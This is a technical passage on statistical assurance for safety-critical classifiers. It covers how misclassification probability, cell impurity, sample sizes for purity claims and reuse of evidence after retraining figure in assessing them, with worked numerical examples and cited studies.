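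Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied what happens when records don't separate the kinds of mistake. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A record of only the total, four mistakes, would be the same if all four were failures to intervene. If a needless intervention counts as a loss of 1 unit and a failure to intervene as 1,000, the total loss from four mistakes could be from 4 to 4,000 units, though the error rate is 0.00008 in every case. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such records can lead to "dangerously optimistic conclusions".

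Zhao's guide lists measures that give more weight to the worst cases. One of them, conditional value-at-risk, averages over only the worst share of outcomes. For example, if every cell has a proven output, and 99% of inputs fall in pure cells and 1% in cells with an impurity of 0.3, the pmi is 0.003, but the average failure probability over the worst 1% of inputs is 0.3. The guide also notes that safety is a property of the whole system, so the consequences of a mistake depend on backups and human supervision too.

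### Where inputs fall within a cell

So far, $h_i$ has meant the impurity of a cell under the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, so in their model impurity is the fraction of the cell's volume where the true label differs. They conjecture that this assumption is usually reasonable because cells are so small that the inputs in each one differ only by noise. Dong and colleagues keep the assumption but say that it "requires justification in safety cases".

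Temperature control gives a case where it fails. A controller that starts cooling a machine at 100 degrees may hold it just above the limit for long periods. Take a cell from 99.01 to 100.01 degrees with the assigned label "safe". The strip from 100.00 to 100.01, where the true label is "too hot", takes up 1% of the cell. But if the machine lingers there, 30% of the cell's readings may fall in the strip:

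| | Share of the cell's size | Share of the cell's readings |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" (99.01 to 100.00) | 99% | 70% |
| "too hot" (100.00 to 100.01) | 1% | 30% |

The impurity is 0.30, while the even-spread assumption gives 0.01. If one reading in 1,000 falls in this cell, it adds 0.0003 to the pmi instead of 0.00001. If the strip instead took up 30% of the cell but received 1% of its readings, the assumption would overstate the impurity by a factor of 30.

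About 10 of 1,000 points drawn evenly from the cell would fall in the strip, compared with about 300 of 1,000 logged readings from the cell. The smoothed profile that Zhao and colleagues use doesn't capture this difference, because it is almost flat within any one cell.

For images, even spreading leaves out the most ordinary kinds of variation. It changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently, whereas brighter light raises nearly all of them at once. The chance that independent changes all go in the same direction is about $2^{-3071}$, so an evenly drawn sample will practically never contain a uniform change of brightness. Dong and colleagues mention lighting as something the distribution within a cell should capture, and according to Zhao's guide, the random changes used in testing should reflect the operational profile.

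### Four ways to score an impure cell

Suppose 95% of inputs fall in pure cells and 5% fall in mixed cells, where 12% of inputs have a true label other than the assigned one. If a verifier has proved that the classifier outputs the assigned label throughout every cell, the classifier gets exactly those inputs wrong, and the true probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006.

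| Rule | Resulting pmi | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Count the mixed cells as failed | 0.05 | knowing which cells are mixed |
| Split each mixed cell into ten | 0.01 | a correct label for each part |
| Add the estimated impurity | 0.006, or about 0.008 with 95% confidence | 200 labelled inputs |
| Exclude the mixed cells | 0, for 95% of inputs | a check during use and a fallback |

Zhao and colleagues count mixed (cross-boundary) cells as failed. Here this gives more than eight times the true pmi.

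Splitting each mixed cell into ten parts that receive equal numbers of inputs gives a tighter figure. Eight parts have only the assigned label, and one has only the other label. The true label changes inside the remaining part, where 20% of inputs have the other label. The constant output is wrong throughout the part with only the other label, and the assessor counts the part that is still mixed as failed, so together they add 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Splitting the mixed part again would bring the figure closer to 0.006. Splitting works when the input is one or two measurements, but images have far too many pixels for it.

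The assessor has to estimate the impurity from a sample before adding it to the failure probability. If the assessor draws 200 inputs from the mixed cells as they occur in use, and 24 have a true label other than the assigned one, the estimate is 0.12. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.165, which gives a pmi of about 0.008. Points drawn evenly from the cells would be unsuitable because they could miss a strip where inputs are frequent, like the one in the temperature cell. If the verifier had not proved that the output is constant, the assessor would also have to add the probability that the output differs from the assigned label.

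Excluding the mixed cells restricts the claim to the other 95% of inputs, on which this classifier makes no mistakes. The system must then recognise inputs from excluded cells and handle them another way, as the ACAS Xu safety net does by taking the answer from the original table. If people handle the excluded 5% and get 2% of them wrong, the combined failure probability is 0.001. If the system keeps answering those inputs itself, the failure probability is still 0.006, even though the claim excludes them.

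The first and last rules need no estimate of the impurity, but they depend on the assessor finding all the mixed cells. If the assessor mistakes a mixed cell for a pure one, the estimate leaves out that cell's full impurity, which still adds to the real pmi.

### Whether natural changes alter the true label

Some recent studies measure how the true label, or the output, changes under variation that occurs in practice. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, checked whether supposedly harmless alterations left the correct answer unchanged. For each kind of alteration, three people who had not seen the original answers judged 200 altered examples. After video compression, 99.5% of the examples were still answerable, and the correct answer stayed the same in 100%.

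If compression changes the answer in none of 200 cases, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it changes the answer less than about 1.5% of the time. That bound is good enough for a benchmark that compares models, but it is 150 times too high to show an impurity below 0.0001.

For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated pictures with gradually increasing snow and other changes to weather and style. A strong change can leave a picture that no longer shows its original class, so they labelled a set of pictures by hand and built a filter to remove such cases. On the hand-labelled pictures, the filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and 12% of those that still did. At those rates, if 5% of the pictures no longer showed their class before filtering, about 0.7% of those that passed the filter would have the same fault. Some of these might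 be unrecognisable and have no true label, in which case they wouldn't count as impurity.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applied natural changes such as shifting and cropping to images that a vision-language model had to answer questions about. For about 37.6% of the images, at least one change altered the model's answer. The paper assumes that the changes preserve meaning, so this figure measures the instability of the output, not the impurity of the surrounding region. For a model this unstable, few regions would pass a check for constant output, and impurity would be a secondary worry.

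None of these studies reports how often the true label changes within small cells under an operational profile, so an assessor who needs that figure would have to measure it.

### How many labels a purity claim takes

Suppose the assessor wants to show that the average impurity $H$ is below 1 in 10,000. The direct way is to draw independent inputs from the operational profile, have the oracle label them, and compare each label with the one assigned to its cell. If $H$ were 0.0001 or more, the chance of seeing no mismatch in $n$ draws would be at most $(1 - 0.0001)^n$. For 95% confidence, this has to be 0.05 or less:

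$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \;\approx\; 29{,}956$$

Testing the classifier directly to the same standard takes the same number of labels, because the calculation is the same with "mistake" in place of "mismatch". If the verifier has proved that the classifier gives the assigned output throughout each cell, a mismatch and a mistake are the same event. Checking the purity of the cells therefore saves no labels when one classifier is tested once, and the proofs are extra work.

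The draws must also be independent. A car that records its sensors ten times a second collects 29,956 readings in about 50 minutes, but neighbouring readings are almost identical, so the full set is equivalent to far fewer independent tests. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption of independent decisions "only approximate, at best".

The true labels can also be hard to get. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the true label of a decision to allow a movement can come from what happened next. After an intervention, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to simulate it. Their model does not include uncertainty about these labels.

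Labelling mistakes make mismatches likely even if every cell is pure. If the oracle mislabels one input in 1,000, about 30 of the 29,956 draws will produce a false mismatch, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in $10^{13}$. A single mismatch raises the required number of draws to about 47,400.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had people relabel a selection of MNIST digits, with about six judgments for each image. The most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the images, and people were not unanimous on 39.6%. Pavlovic and colleagues selected the images with ambiguous digits in mind, so these rates do not apply to MNIST as a whole. Each person labelled about 70 images on average. At that rate, six judgments on each of 29,956 digits would take about 2,570 people.

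They also relabelled images that a network had generated by blending two different digits and that another model had originally labelled. People's most common answer differed from the model's label for about 33% of these images. Using a model instead of people to label images would save effort, but its labels would be least reliable on images between classes, where impurity is most likely.

Other evidence of purity can reduce the number of labels needed. If everyone accepts that 95% of inputs fall in pure cells, the assessor needs to test only the other 5%, where the average impurity must be below 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002. That takes 1,497 labelled inputs without a mismatch, about a twentieth of the original number. This works only if the accepted cells are almost perfectly pure, because an unnoticed average impurity of 0.0001 there would use up 95% of the 0.0001 allowance.

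### Reusing the evidence after retraining

Retraining the classifier does not change $H$, which depends only on the operational profile, the true labels and the labels assigned to the cells. If an assessor has shown that $H$ is below 0.0001, that bound still applies to the next version of the classifier. The verifier has to prove that the new version outputs the assigned label in every cell, which takes computing time but no new labels.

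A labelled test set can also be reused, but it becomes weaker evidence with each use. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each with a true pmi of exactly 0.0001, and test them on the same 29,956 inputs. Each version has a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If the versions fail on different inputs, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developers would naturally choose a version that passed. The purity evidence doesn't have this problem, because the assessor tests $H$ once and the result is the same for every version.

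Evidence from past use is harder to transfer to a new version of the software. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses a vehicle's safe operation before a software change to support claims about its safety afterwards. That work assumes the change was an improvement. The purity evidence needs no such assumption, because the verifier checks the new version directly.

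The reuse gives a loose bound when the new version is more accurate than the assigned labels. A perfect classifier disagrees with the assigned label on exactly the inputs where that label is wrong, so its $A$ equals $H$. The assessor doesn't know that the classifier is correct on these inputs, and so can claim only that its pmi is at most $A + H = 2H$, although the true pmi is zero.

The assigned labels must stay the same. If the old classifier labelled the empty cells by vote, the assessor should keep those labels and check the new version against them, because a vote by the new version could change the labels and would invalidate the old evidence. Splitting the cells is harmless if each part inherits its cell's label, because every input keeps its assigned label and $H$ doesn't change. An assessor can therefore use smaller cells when the verifier can't handle the original ones.

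The operational profile must also stay the same, though an assessor can allow for limited change. If no input becomes more than $r$ times as likely, the new average impurity is at most $rH$. With $r = 5$, a bound of 0.0001 becomes 0.0005. This bound doesn't cover inputs that never occurred before, since no finite $r$ applies to them.

In that case, the assessor can label just the new inputs. Suppose a new scanner supplies 10% of the forms, while the other 90% arrive as before, with an impurity below 0.0001. The old forms then add at most 0.00009. To keep the total below 0.0002, the impurity of the new forms must be below 0.0011, and showing this takes 2,722 labelled new forms without a mismatch. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the bound on the total has at least 90% confidence.
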